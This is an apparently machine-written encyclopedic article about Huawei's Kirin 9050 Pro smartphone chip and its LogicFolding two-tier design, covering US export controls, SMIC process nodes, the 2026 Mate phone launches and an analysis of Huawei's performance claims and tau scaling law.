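# Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro: the first smartphone chip built with LogicFolding

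## Huawei's phone chips under export controls and the plan of May 2026

The Kirin 9050 Pro is a smartphone processor that the Chinese electronics company Huawei designed for its own phones and released in September 2026. Huawei used it to introduce LogicFolding, its name for spreading a circuit over two stacked layers of silicon to shorten the wires between the circuit's parts. Chipmakers usually improve chips by making the transistors smaller, but US export controls keep Huawei from getting the machines that do this best. LogicFolding is Huawei's attempt to keep improving its chips without those machines.

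A phone's main processor is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines processor cores, graphics, an AI unit, the modem and memory controllers in one component. Huawei's flagship Kirin SoCs of 2023 to 2025 each consisted of a single die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer that holds many copies. He Tingbo (family name He), who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, calls the phone SoC an unusual case in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), because one chip makes up the entire system. A data centre can spread its work over thousands of processors, but a phone relies on one SoC that must run on a few watts and keep the case cool enough to hold.

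Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, designs the Kirin chips, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips designed by other companies) manufactures them. Taiwan's TSMC made Huawei's flagship chips until 2020. China's SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) made the Kirin flagship chips of 2023 to 2025.

### Node names and the light that prints the circuits

A process node is one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technique, with its own limits on transistor size and wire spacing. Nodes have names such as "7 nm" or "5 nm" (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but the names don't correspond to any particular measurement. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin chip made on SMIC's N+3 process, which belongs to the 7 nm class, and measured its cross-sections under an electron microscope. STEEL is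 the teardown laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Measured centre to centre, neighbouring transistor gates were 57 nm apart and the most tightly packed wires were 32.5 nm apart.

The article's title comes from an oddity in those numbers. Intel's 18A process, nominally 1.8 nm, currently ships with its finest wires 36 nm apart, farther apart than SMIC's. Yet N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area than the high-density version of 18A, because the wire spacing on one layer is only one of many limits on a layout. Transistor density, usually measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better guide for comparing nodes than the label or any single distance.

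Lithography largely determines how small these distances can get. In this step, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, says its highest-resolution deep-ultraviolet (DUV) systems use 193 nm light and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) systems use 13.5 nm light. Its first pre-production EUV machine, shipped in 2010, reduced the smallest printable feature from more than 30 nm to 13 nm. No other company makes EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. DUV still prints most layers on every advanced chip, so a factory without EUV has trouble mainly with the finest layers.

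SMIC can get round this problem by printing a coarse row of ridges, coating their side walls with a thin film and then removing the ridges, which leaves two lines for each ridge. Doing this twice gives four. STEEL Team and colleagues worked out that SMIC starts the fins of its N+3 transistors (the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current) from a pattern with a spacing of 128 nm and ends up with fins about 32 nm apart. SMIC appears to make the finest wires by the same fourfold method. TSMC's N6, a process of similar density, needs only one doubling for the corresponding layer. Each extra round adds steps and cost, and makes the layers more likely to be misaligned.

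China has no known supply of EUV machines. According to Verdict, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked ASML whether one might have reached the country, and ASML denied having shipped any there. In October 2026, Richard Yu, chairman of Huawei's consumer business, said China still depended on DUV while domestic teams worked on EUV equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

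### Losing TSMC in 2020

The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. From then on, companies needed a licence to export American items to Huawei. But Huawei could still design chips with American software and have a foreign foundry make them on American equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce moved to stop this practice in May 2020 and described it in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Under the new rule, a foundry anywhere in the world needed a US licence to supply Huawei with chips of Huawei's design if it made them on certain American equipment. Foundries got 120 days to deliver what they already had in production.

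TSMC stopped taking new Huawei orders that same month. In August Yu said at an event in Shenzhen that supplies of the flagship Kirin would end after 15 September, and that the Mate 40, with its Kirin 9000 processor, would be the last phone to carry Huawei's most advanced chip. He called this a "huge loss", according to Caixin's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020), and regretted that Huawei had invested in designing chips but never in manufacturing them.

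Ten days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) also restricted Huawei's main alternative, buying chips designed by other companies. It extended the licence requirement to foreign chips developed or produced with American software or technology, whoever had designed them, and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list. Huawei's flagship phones then used processors from the American company Qualcomm, but the export controls limited these to versions without 5G.

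The controls hit Huawei hard because it had had early access to TSMC's most advanced processes. STEEL Team and colleagues describe Huawei as one of TSMC's largest customers before the controls, the only customer to use its first EUV process, and among the first, alongside Apple, to use its 5 nm process, N5. Huawei's Kirin 9000 of 2020 was an N5 chip. According to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, the United States extended its restrictions in 2022 from Huawei to China's whole semiconductor industry, which also put pressure on the Chinese foundries Huawei might turn to.

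### The return of the Kirin, 2023 to 2025

Flagship Kirin chips returned without warning in 2023, in the Mate 60 Pro phone. The analysis firm TechInsights opened the phone and identified SMIC as the maker of its processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* identifies the process as N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm technology. It was the most advanced non-EUV process capable of supporting a full SoC, including on-chip memory, that the firm had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry. The processor and graphics cores were also Chinese designs.

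This was still a step back for the chip's designers, from TSMC's 5 nm process to a 7 nm one. The Kirin 9000 had three AI cores, two larger and one small. The chips on N+2 had one of each, probably to save area, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. Huawei stayed on N+2 for the Kirin 9010 and 9020 and moved to N+3 only with the Kirin 9030 family in late 2025.

Clock speed shows how slowly things moved. The prime core is the fastest single processor core in the SoC, and He Tingbo lists its maximum frequency in each year's leading chip:

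| Year | Chip | SMIC process | Prime-core clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kirin 9000S | N+2 | 2.6 GHz |
| 2024 | Kirin 9020 | N+2 | 2.65 GHz |
| 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | N+3 | 2.75 GHz |

That is a gain of just under 6% in two years. For the middle row, STEEL Team and colleagues instead give the Kirin 9020 a clock of 2.5 GHz, which would make the step to the Kirin 9030 Pro 10% rather than about 4%. The table is probably more reliable, because they had not taken a Kirin 9020 apart themselves and Huawei presumably knows the rating of its own chip. With either figure, the prime core stayed below 3 GHz.

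Despite the slow progress, Huawei had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to a figure the company gave in October 2026 and reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

### The Kirin 9030 Pro and the N+3 process

Huawei bases most of its claims for the Kirin 9050 Pro on comparisons with the Kirin 9030 Pro, which powered the top phones of the Mate 80 series. Lee calls the 9030 Pro the most advanced chip made in China when it launched.

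TechInsights described SMIC's N+3 process in rather different tones in two reports a week apart. On 11 December 2025, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called it a scaled evolution of the 7 nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) referred to performance "approaching 5nm-class technology". Only subscribers can see the firm's measurements, so readers of the public summaries could come away with either impression.

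In June 2026, the SemiAnalysis laboratory published transistor densities for N+3 and TSMC's N6, calculated the same way. The N6 figure came from a cheap phone chip, the MediaTek Helio G99. N+3 came out at 113.4 MTr/mm² and N6 at 107.7, so SMIC's process was about 5% denser, even though N6 uses EUV and N+3 does not. SemiAnalysis also sketches a possible successor to N+3 at 137.8 MTr/mm² and calls that figure "on par with TSMC N5". If that is right, N+3 is about 18% less dense than the 5 nm class, and the more sober of the two TechInsights descriptions is the better one. It would also mean that Huawei's best phone chip of 2025 was made on a less dense process than the one it had used in 2020.

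SMIC achieved this partly by shrinking features and partly by changing the layout. The standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat millions of times to build logic, went from 252 nm high on N+2 to 228 nm on N+3, and the distance between gates shrank by nearly a tenth. SMIC also saves space by placing each gate's electrical contact directly on top of the working transistor, rather than off to one side as in N6.

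Huawei used the space it saved for more hardware. The Kirin 9030 Pro's die has almost the same area as its predecessor's, about 140 mm², but holds four middle-sized processor cores instead of three, six graphics units instead of four, one more small AI core and bigger caches. Graphics improved the most. The new chip was 70% faster than the old one in 3DMark Wild Life Extreme, a standard benchmark.

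The chip performed poorly against its competitors. STEEL Team and colleagues gathered results from independent testers and found that it matched Android flagships three years older. The graphics units of the leading Qualcomm and MediaTek chips were about 2.4 to 2.6 times as fast in the same benchmark. In integer calculations, the whole-number work common to most software, Arm's newest large core was twice as fast as Huawei's prime core, and the large core of Apple's M5, a computer chip, was 2.7 times as fast. Huawei's chip compared even worse on power efficiency. Its prime core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small, battery-saving cores did 20% more integer work on one watt.

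The manufacturing process is clearly not responsible for all of the shortfall. Per clock cycle, the prime core does about as much work as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design, and a better process would not change that figure. Apple's M1 core of 2020, at a similar 4.5 watts, does 35% more work per cycle and is 57% faster in absolute terms. The analysis attributes the shortfall to both the process and the core designs, which are connected because a denser process gives designers more transistors to spend on a wider core and lets it run at a lower voltage. Raising density and lowering voltage without a new process would therefore address the central problem, and this is roughly what Huawei says LogicFolding does.

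### What Huawei announced on 25 May 2026

He Tingbo presented the plan in a keynote at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS) in Shanghai, an academic conference of the engineering association IEEE. She framed it as a necessity. "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," she said, referring to the shrinking of transistors, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore’s Law in Chip Industry* reports that she also said Huawei's chips had entered a "saturation stage" after the Kirin 9030 Pro.

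These two statements are only partly consistent. The move from N+2 to N+3 was a real shrink, and it came in 2025, well after the supposed plateau. "Plateaued" makes more sense as a comparison with 2020, since SMIC had yet to bring Huawei back to the density of TSMC's N5. On saturation, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, a second paper that He Tingbo published in September 2026, holds that shrinking past 7 nm requires EUV. SemiAnalysis, however, thinks SMIC could reach N5's density with DUV alone, but more slowly than it reached N+3, at higher cost and with less margin for error. Either way, Huawei could not count on SMIC for a quick improvement.

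In a statement on the day of the announcement, Huawei (2026) said that the Kirin chips due in autumn 2026 would be the first with LogicFolding, and that by 2031 its high-end chips should have a transistor density equivalent to that of 1.4 nm processes. Both plans are based on what Huawei calls the tau (τ) scaling law, a proposal to judge progress by how much signal delay falls instead of by how small transistors get. Huawei also said it had mass-produced 381 chips on this principle in six years. By its own account, none of the Kirins among them used LogicFolding, so the figure is not evidence that the stacking works. TechNode (2026) reported that the new chip would probably appear in the Mate 90 phones in September.

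The autumn promise depended on hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon without solder. He Tingbo calls the process "closer to welding than to packaging". A machine lines up two finished wafers face to face, presses them together and slowly heats them. The glass-like oxide on the two surfaces bonds into one layer, while the copper pads set into each surface expand until they touch and fuse. Each fused pair of pads forms a tiny vertical wire between the two dies.

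Huawei had working samples by the time of the keynote. He Tingbo marked the 2026 chip as existing silicon, with a prime core at 3.1 GHz and a density of 238 MTr/mm² by Huawei's count. She also listed the 2027 chip, at 3.39 GHz, as silicon. The later entries, 3.71 GHz for 2028 and 4 GHz for 2029, were designs that nobody had yet made. The promise for the autumn was therefore fairly safe, but the one for 2031 depended on chips that did not yet exist.

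The word "equivalent" matters in the 2031 target because Huawei counts the transistors of all stacked layers against the area the chip covers seen from above. A second layer therefore raises the figure even if neither layer has become finer. STEEL Team and colleagues converted the roadmap to the measure they use for other manufacturers and got 215 MTr/mm² in 2030, then 295 in 2031. They see three ways to make that jump: a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV, or very aggressive shrinking with DUV. The first would fit what Huawei has published, since He Tingbo expects stacks of three, four and more layers over the next decade. Other companies also stack chips. SemiAnalysis puts a 2026 accelerator from the American company AMD at a theoretical 460 MTr/mm² by Huawei's counting method, well above Huawei's goal for 2031.

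Some reports overstated Huawei's target. Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) reported that Huawei aimed to match the performance of 1.4 nm chips, but Huawei's statement promised only their density. The two can differ widely, as in the Kirin 9030 Pro, whose process is as dense as TSMC's N6 but whose prime core performs worse than Apple's small cores. Zhang Binlei, an analyst cited in Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), called the architecture an engineering breakthrough but warned against equating it with a true 1.4 nm process. TechInsights was more dismissive, writing in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that "there's little new here". TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips by 2028, three years before Huawei's target date.

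## The chips and phones that went on sale

Huawei released the promised chip on 7 September 2026. At an event in Guangzhou, Richard Yu presented the Kirin 9050 Pro and the first phone to use it, the Mate XT 2, a "tri-fold" whose screen folds in two places. According to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Huawei had not introduced a new Kirin at a flagship launch since the Mate 40 six years earlier. The Kirins in between got much less publicity. When the Mate 80 series came out in 2025, for example, TechInsights noted that Huawei offered few technical details.

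The Mate XT 2 unfolds to a 10.2-inch screen and weighs 299 grams. TechNode gave a starting price of 19,999 yuan ($2,980) and a sale date of 12 September. The base version has 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. The most expensive version costs 24,999 yuan, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), and has 1 TB of storage and a display that can turn black for anyone looking from the side.

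LogicFolding first reached the public in a foldable phone that few people would buy. TrendForce expects foldables to make up about 2% of the world smartphone market in 2026. Huawei dominates the foldable market in China, with a 68% share in the second quarter, according to a Reuters figure cited by Lin in *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro*.

Huawei followed with its conventional flagships, the Mate 90 series, which it launched online on 1 October, China's National Day. All five models went on sale that day without the usual pre-orders, according to *Huawei Mate 90, Pro, Pro Max, Pro Collector’s Edition* (Jin, 2026). The series comes in 53 versions, counting every combination of model, memory and other options, at 5,999 to 18,999 yuan, according to *华为 Mate 90 Pro Max 深度体验* (爱范儿, 2026), a review on a Chinese technology site.

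### Which phones have a folded chip

Four of the six phones have a LogicFolding chip. The two cheapest do not.

| Phone | Chip | Folded? | Starting price (yuan) | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate XT 2 | Kirin 9050 Pro | Yes | 19,999 | 12 September |
| Mate 90 | Kirin 9030 | No | 5,999 | 1 October |
| Mate 90 Pro | Kirin 9035 | Almost certainly not | 6,999 | 1 October |
| Mate 90 Pro Max | Kirin 9050 or 9050 Pro | Yes | 9,499 | 1 October |
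| Mate 90 Pro Max Collector's Edition | Kirin 9050 Pro | Yes | 10,999 | 1 October |
| Mate 90 RS Ultimate Design | Kirin 9050 Pro | Yes | 12,999 | 1 October |

Huawei's marketing made this hard to see. In the company's press release, available on LiveNews.co.nz as *Huawei Launches the HUAWEI Mate 90 Series* (2026), Yu described the phones as "equipped with the flagship Tau chipset across the entire series". Chu (2026) went further in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, and introduced the whole series as running on tau chips with logic folding.

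A tau chip doesn't have to use LogicFolding, and none of the Kirins among the 381 tau chips that Huawei counted in May did. In the press release, Huawei uses the word "LogicFolding" for the chip in the Mate 90 Pro Max and for the Kirin 9050 Pro, but not for the Kirin 9035 or the Kirin 9030.

The Kirin 9030 in the standard Mate 90 is also too old to be a folded chip. *Huawei Mate 80 Pro (SGT-AL50) Deep Dive Teardown* (TechInsights, 2026) documents the same chip in an earlier phone and was published two months before Huawei announced LogicFolding. Huawei said the Kirins of autumn 2026 would be the first to use the technique, so the standard Mate 90 has a chip from the previous generation.

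There is less evidence about the Kirin 9035. Ten days before the launch, 快科技's *华为Mate 90 Pro搭载麒麟9035芯片！Pro Max独享麒麟9050 Pro* (2026), a Chinese news report based on leaks, predicted that it would be a Kirin 9030 with the same architecture and a higher clock speed. The report is weak evidence, because it also predicted that Huawei would drop the plain Kirin 9050, which seems to have been wrong. But the announced specifications also suggest a faster Kirin 9030. According to Jin (2026), in *Huawei представила Kirin 9050 Pro*, the Kirin 9035 runs at up to 2.85 GHz, against 2.75 GHz for the Kirin 9030 Pro, and Huawei claims gains of 11% for its processor cores and 10% for its graphics. A tuned version of the old design could plausibly deliver those gains. The claimed 51% gain in AI computing is too large for such a small rise in clock speed, so Huawei probably changed something in the AI unit or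 its software. But Huawei didn't advertise the Kirin 9035 as a folded chip, which it had every reason to do if it was one.

The reports differ most on which chip is in the ordinary Mate 90 Pro Max. Chu and Jin both list the Kirin 9050 Pro. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) lists that chip only for the Collector's Edition and the RS. Huawei's press release does the same, but calls the Collector's Edition the "Premium Edition" in English. For the ordinary Pro Max, it mentions a "LogicFolding Tau Chip" with five million connections between its dies but gives no model number.

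A promotional post on the Chinese portal ifeng.com could reconcile these accounts. *登顶之路不只有一条，华为Mate 90全系韬芯片踏光向前* (郭局, 2026) says the ordinary Pro Max comes with either a Kirin 9050 or a Kirin 9050 Pro, and describes both as logic-folding chips. If the chip varies by version, Huawei had a good reason not to name a single model. The chip may depend on memory size, though this is a guess. The best-selling version has 16 GB, and 中关村在线's *华为 Mate 90 Pro Max 12GB/512GB手机参数*, on a Chinese product-comparison site, lists one with 12 GB. Neither Huawei's press release nor 郭局 explains how the plain 9050 differs from the Pro. Either way, 9,499 yuan is the lowest price at which Huawei sold a logic-folding chip at these launches.

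### What Huawei announced about the Kirin 9050 Pro

The Kirin 9050 Pro has nine processor cores, which Huawei groups under the name Lingxi. Jin lists one at 3.1 GHz, two at 2.7 GHz, four at 2.2 GHz and two at 1.75 GHz. The fast cores handle demanding work, and the slow ones save power on light tasks. The fastest core's speed matches the figure in He Tingbo's May roadmap, and the chip is the first Kirin flagship since Huawei's return in 2023 to pass 3 GHz. Companies with access to better manufacturing processes still make faster chips. On the day of the Mate XT 2 launch, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi announced a phone with its own 3 nm processor, the XRING O3, which reaches 4.35 GHz, according to TrendForce.

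The nine cores can run 16 threads, or streams of instructions, at once, so seven must run two threads each and the other two, presumably the smallest, one each. Huawei calls this feature hyper-threading. It lets a core switch to a second thread when the first has to wait for data. The Kirin 9030 Pro also had nine cores but only 14 threads, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026). Some of the new chip's gain in multi-core work may therefore come from two more cores being able to run a second thread.

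Huawei doubled the compute units and cache of its Maleoon graphics processor, according to IT之家. Yet the company claims only a little over 40% more rendering performance. If both figures are relative to the Kirin 9030 Pro, each unit does about 30% less work than before. Memory bandwidth could be limiting the units, or Huawei could be running more of them at a lower speed and voltage to save power. The second explanation would fit He Tingbo's advice, reported in *High-end chip from Huawei released*, to use the time saved by shorter wires to lower voltage and frequency instead of raising peak speed.

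The graphics processor also has hardware for ray tracing, which calculates reflections and shadows by following individual rays of light. Huawei gave a peak of 50 million rays per second for the Mate XT 2, as Lin reported, and 55 million in the Mate 90 press release three and a half weeks later. Huawei didn't explain the difference in the release, but perhaps the Mate 90, a conventional phone, can run the same graphics hardware faster because it gets rid of heat more easily than a very thin tri-fold.

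The NPU, the part of the chip that runs AI models, uses Huawei's Da Vinci architecture. Huawei claims 140% more AI performance and says the NPU can run, on the phone itself, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Lin identifies the model as Pangu 30B-A2B and mentions organising photo albums as one use.

It is a mixture-of-experts model, so part of it is made up of many smaller networks, the "experts", and a selector picks only a few of them for each piece of text or image. By the usual naming convention, "A2B" means that about two billion parameters are active at any moment. The amount of calculation is therefore closer to that of a two-billion-parameter model, which is far more manageable for a phone.

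Memory use is harder to reduce, because the phone needs access to all 30 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, they take up 15 GB, which would nearly fill the memory of a 16 GB phone and would not fit in a 12 GB one. Huawei must either compress the model further or leave part of it in slower storage and fetch experts when the selector picks them. Both are feasible, but further compression can reduce accuracy, and fetching experts from storage can slow the model down. In its press release, Huawei offers the model on the Pro Max and higher-end phones without saying how fast it runs, so we can conclude little more than that the model works on the phone.

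The rest of the chip includes a new image processor, a Balong modem with satellite links and a separate security processor.

### What the launch percentages compare

Huawei reported two quite different sets of gains for the same chip because it compared each new phone with a different predecessor. The figures below come from the launch reports by TrendForce, Jin and 郭局.

| New phone and its predecessor | Whole device | Processor cores | Graphics | NPU |
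|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate XT 2 and Mate XTs | 42% | 24% single-core, 52% multi-core | 142% | not given |
| Mate 90 Pro Max and Mate 80 Pro Max | 31% | over 23% multi-core | over 40% | 140% |
| Mate 90 Pro and Mate 80 Pro | 20% | 11% | 10% | 51% |
| Mate 90 and Mate 80 | 27% | 13% | 54% | 13% |

The Mate XTs, Huawei's previous tri-fold, had the Kirin 9020, so the 42% improvement covers two generations of chips, the first of which included SMIC's move from N+2 to N+3. The Mate 80 Pro Max had the Kirin 9030 Pro, so the 31% covers one generation. *High-end chip from Huawei released* obscured this difference by reporting the 42% as an improvement "over the previous generation chip".

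The two graphics figures differ mainly because they use different baselines. SemiAnalysis had found the Kirin 9030 Pro 70% faster than its predecessor in a standard graphics benchmark. A further 40% gain would bring the total to 138%, close to the 142% that Huawei claimed over the Kirin 9020. This agreement offers some reassurance that Huawei didn't inflate either number, at least relative to the other.

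Much of the 24% single-core gain comes from clock speed. By He Tingbo's figures, the prime core's clock is 17% faster than the Kirin 9020's. SemiAnalysis gives a lower clock speed for the Kirin 9020, and by that figure the increase would account for the entire 24%. Shorter wires should allow faster clocks, so the single-core gain is the launch figure most closely connected to LogicFolding, but the comparison also includes a change of manufacturing process.

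The whole-device percentages are much less informative about the technique. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li, Ma and Chu, 2026) quotes a Huawei statement that credits the 42% to the coordination of software, hardware, chips and cloud computing. The Mate XT 2 was also the first Huawei phone to run HarmonyOS 7, a new version of the company's operating system. TechNode reported a 36-minute gain in battery life, which Huawei attributed to the combination of the chip, the operating system and its scheduling software.

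The 31% figure has a better baseline but a similar problem. Between the Mate 80 Pro Max and the Mate 90 Pro Max, Huawei changed the operating system, doubled the number of graphics units and let more cores handle two threads, as well as folding the chip. LogicFolding's second die provides room for the extra graphics units, but a larger flat chip could also provide that room, so any gain from them wouldn't show that folding a circuit makes it faster.

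The cheaper phones are the best comparison because they improved without a folded chip. Huawei claims a 20% improvement for the Mate 90 Pro, but the processor cores and graphics of its Kirin 9035 gained at most 11%, so something else, such as the operating system or the AI unit, must have contributed substantially. The Mate 90 improved by 27% with a chip that Huawei had sold in another phone the year before. If software helped the Pro Max as much as it helped the cheaper phones, the folded chip could account for only a small part of the Pro Max's 31% improvement. The baselines differ from phone to phone, so subtracting one percentage from another would give false precision.

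Measuring the effect of LogicFolding alone would require comparing two versions of the same circuit, one flat and one folded, made on the same process and running the same software. No two phones on sale allow this comparison. Huawei's laboratory figures for power at equal performance at least compare parts of the chip instead of whole phones.

### Early sales

Customers in China bought more than 270,000 Mate 90 phones from 1 to 4 October, according to 爱范儿. The figure counts sales to customers, not deliveries to shops. About 40% were one version, the Mate 90 Pro Max with 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage, which sells for 9,999 yuan. That is roughly 108,000 phones with a folded chip, not counting the other Pro Max versions, the Collector's Edition, the RS or the Mate XT 2.

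The demand for the Pro Max is notable because the Mate 90 cost 4,000 yuan less. The chip can't account for all of that demand. The Pro Max also has a 200-megapixel telephoto camera with an unusually large sensor, and it and the RS introduced support for four SIM cards, with three on standby at once. Huawei was also already doing well before these launches. Its share of Chinese smartphone shipments rose from 18.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 22.6% a year later, while the market shrank by 4.3%, according to figures Lin cites from the market researcher IDC.

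Both launches were for the Chinese market. As of 1 October, Huawei had not confirmed whether it would sell the Collector's Edition in other countries, according to Gizchina's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max Collector's Edition Officially Unveiled* (2026).

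## How LogicFolding works in Huawei's published design

Huawei has published enough of the design to work out what folding should do, although the launch figures don't isolate the effect of folding from that of Huawei's other changes. He Tingbo explained the method in her May 2026 paper. On 3 July she released a revised version with more about the manufacturing, according to the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报, *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数*, 2026).

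### The path that limits the clock

A processor core works in steps timed by a clock signal. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers pass their bits to a network of logic gates, which computes a result. The result has to reach the next set of registers before the next tick, or those registers store a wrong value.

The slowest route from one set of registers to the next, called the critical path, therefore limits the clock speed of the whole core. The prime core of the Kirin 9030 Pro runs at 2.75 GHz, which allows 364 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for each step. The new chip's runs at 3.1 GHz, which allows 323. To reach that speed, Huawei had to take about 41 picoseconds off the critical path and speed up every other path that needed more than 323.

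Part of this time is spent switching gates, and the rest is spent moving signals through wires. He Tingbo writes that the resistance and capacitance of local wiring now add several times as much delay as the transistor's own switching. A designer who can't get faster transistors can therefore still reduce the delay a lot by shortening the wires.

### Why shorter wires are faster

To send a signal down a wire, a gate has to charge the wire to a new voltage. The wire's capacitance (C) determines how much charge this takes, and its resistance (R) limits how fast the charge can flow. The delay is proportional to R × C. Li, in *Electrical Characteristics of CMOS*, a set of lecture notes from Taiwan's National Central University, gives the resistance as

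R = ρL / (tW)

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal and L, t and W are the wire's length, thickness and width. Resistance grows in proportion to length, and so does capacitance. Their product grows with the square of the length. A wire half as long has a quarter of the delay, and a wire 30% shorter has about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

This applies to a wire without buffers, the small circuits that designers place along long wires to receive the signal and send it on at full strength. If buffers divide a wire into n equal pieces, each piece has 1/n² of the original delay, so together they have 1/n of it, plus the delay of the buffers. With the best spacing, delay grows only in proportion to length, so halving the wire saves half the delay instead of three quarters. It also saves half the buffers and the power they use.

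By the same formula, shrinking a chip does little to speed up its wires. Halving a wire's length, width and thickness doubles its resistance and roughly halves its capacitance, so the delay stays about the same. But transistors get faster when they shrink, so over successive chip generations wire delay has taken up a growing share of the time for each step.

### From wire delay to a "scaling law"

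The product R × C is a time constant, which engineers write as the Greek letter τ (tau). Huawei's tau scaling law is named after it, as Silicon Semiconductor notes. He Tingbo argues that smaller transistors made chips better only because signals took less time to switch and to travel.

She extends τ from single wires to whole systems. There is one τ for the transistor, one for the circuit, one for the chip and one for the system, and together they span about twelve orders of magnitude, from picoseconds to seconds. Each generation should divide τ by a factor α:

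τ(next generation) = τ(this generation) / α

She estimates from Huawei's experience that α is about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for safety-critical autonomous systems and up to 10 for AI workloads.

Tau scaling is hard to test as a law. She writes the overall τ as a function of the four delays but doesn't give the function or say which delay in a phone falls by a factor of 1.3 a year. It can't be the length of the prime core's clock cycle, because that core's clock speed rose by less than 6% in total from 2023 to 2025, and her roadmap projects increases of 13% in 2026 and then 8 to 9% a year until 2029. Tau scaling is more useful as advice to designers, who can compare a faster transistor, a shorter wire and a quicker network in the same unit.

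Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, points out in an interview with LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report* that Moore's law also had an economic side, which τ lacks. Doubling the transistors for roughly the same cost per area made each transistor cheaper. Folding offers no such saving, because a second layer of transistors needs a second wafer. 经济观察报 reports that adding a second wafer nearly doubles the use of equipment and materials, although each wafer yields more chips because each chip covers less area.

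The tau law also leaves out energy, as He Tingbo acknowledges. A system that runs ten times faster on ten times the power would still satisfy it. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically* (Zhou, 2026) reports that her September paper attributes most of a chip's power use to the wires, so shorter wires do help reduce it.

### Splitting a path between two tiers

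Huawei calls each layer of working transistors a tier. Suppose a block of logic fills a square 1 mm on each side. If a designer moves half its gates to a second tier, each tier needs only half the area, a square about 0.71 mm on each side. Sideways distances shrink by about 29%, and the distance between the tiers is very short by comparison. Individual paths can gain more. A path that ran from one side of the block to the other can cross to the second tier halfway and double back, putting its two ends one above the other.

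He Tingbo reports three results for "a representative processing core", which she doesn't identify:

- about 30% less wire length
- over 50% fewer clock buffers
- 25% less clock skew

The first figure almost exactly matches the geometric prediction for a block split evenly in two, which suggests that Huawei folded most of that core rather than just a few paths in it.

The other two figures concern the clock signal, which reaches every register in the core through a branching tree of wires and buffers. A smaller footprint needs a smaller tree. Skew is the difference in when the same tick reaches different registers. If the register at the end of a path gets its tick 10 picoseconds early, the logic on that path has 10 picoseconds less to finish, so designers have to leave a margin for skew in every step. Reducing skew shrinks that margin and leaves more time for the logic.

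These figures are roughly compatible with the 13% rise in clock speed that Huawei reports, which requires a critical path about 11% quicker. If the wires have buffers and become 30% shorter, they would have to account for about 38% of the path's original delay to save that much. Had they made up three quarters of the delay, the same cut would have allowed a clock 29% faster. So the gain is smaller than one might expect if wiring causes several times as much delay as switching, as claimed. One likely reason is that some of the wiring lies inside the standard cells, and moving whole cells to another tier doesn't shorten it.

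Folding may not account for the entire gain. Huawei also adjusts each chip's clock skew after manufacture, and He Tingbo says this alone improves SoC performance by more than 5%. The same adjustment could presumably help a flat chip.

Folding also speeds up on-chip memory (SRAM), a grid of cells with long wires that select rows and read out bits. Folding the grid shortens these wires, and Huawei reports operating frequencies more than 40% higher. Huawei also spread the chip's main data network over both tiers, which reduced the network's footprint by 55%. Splitting the same network evenly would only halve its footprint, so its total area must also have shrunk by about 10%.

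Each vertical connection between tiers adds resistance and capacitance. He Tingbo's test for each layer is therefore whether shorter wires and a larger effective silicon area save more time than the vertical connections add. She judges that critical paths in phone chips and memory already meet this test. In other cases, the result depends on the workload and on how small the vertical connections become.

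### The gear ratio

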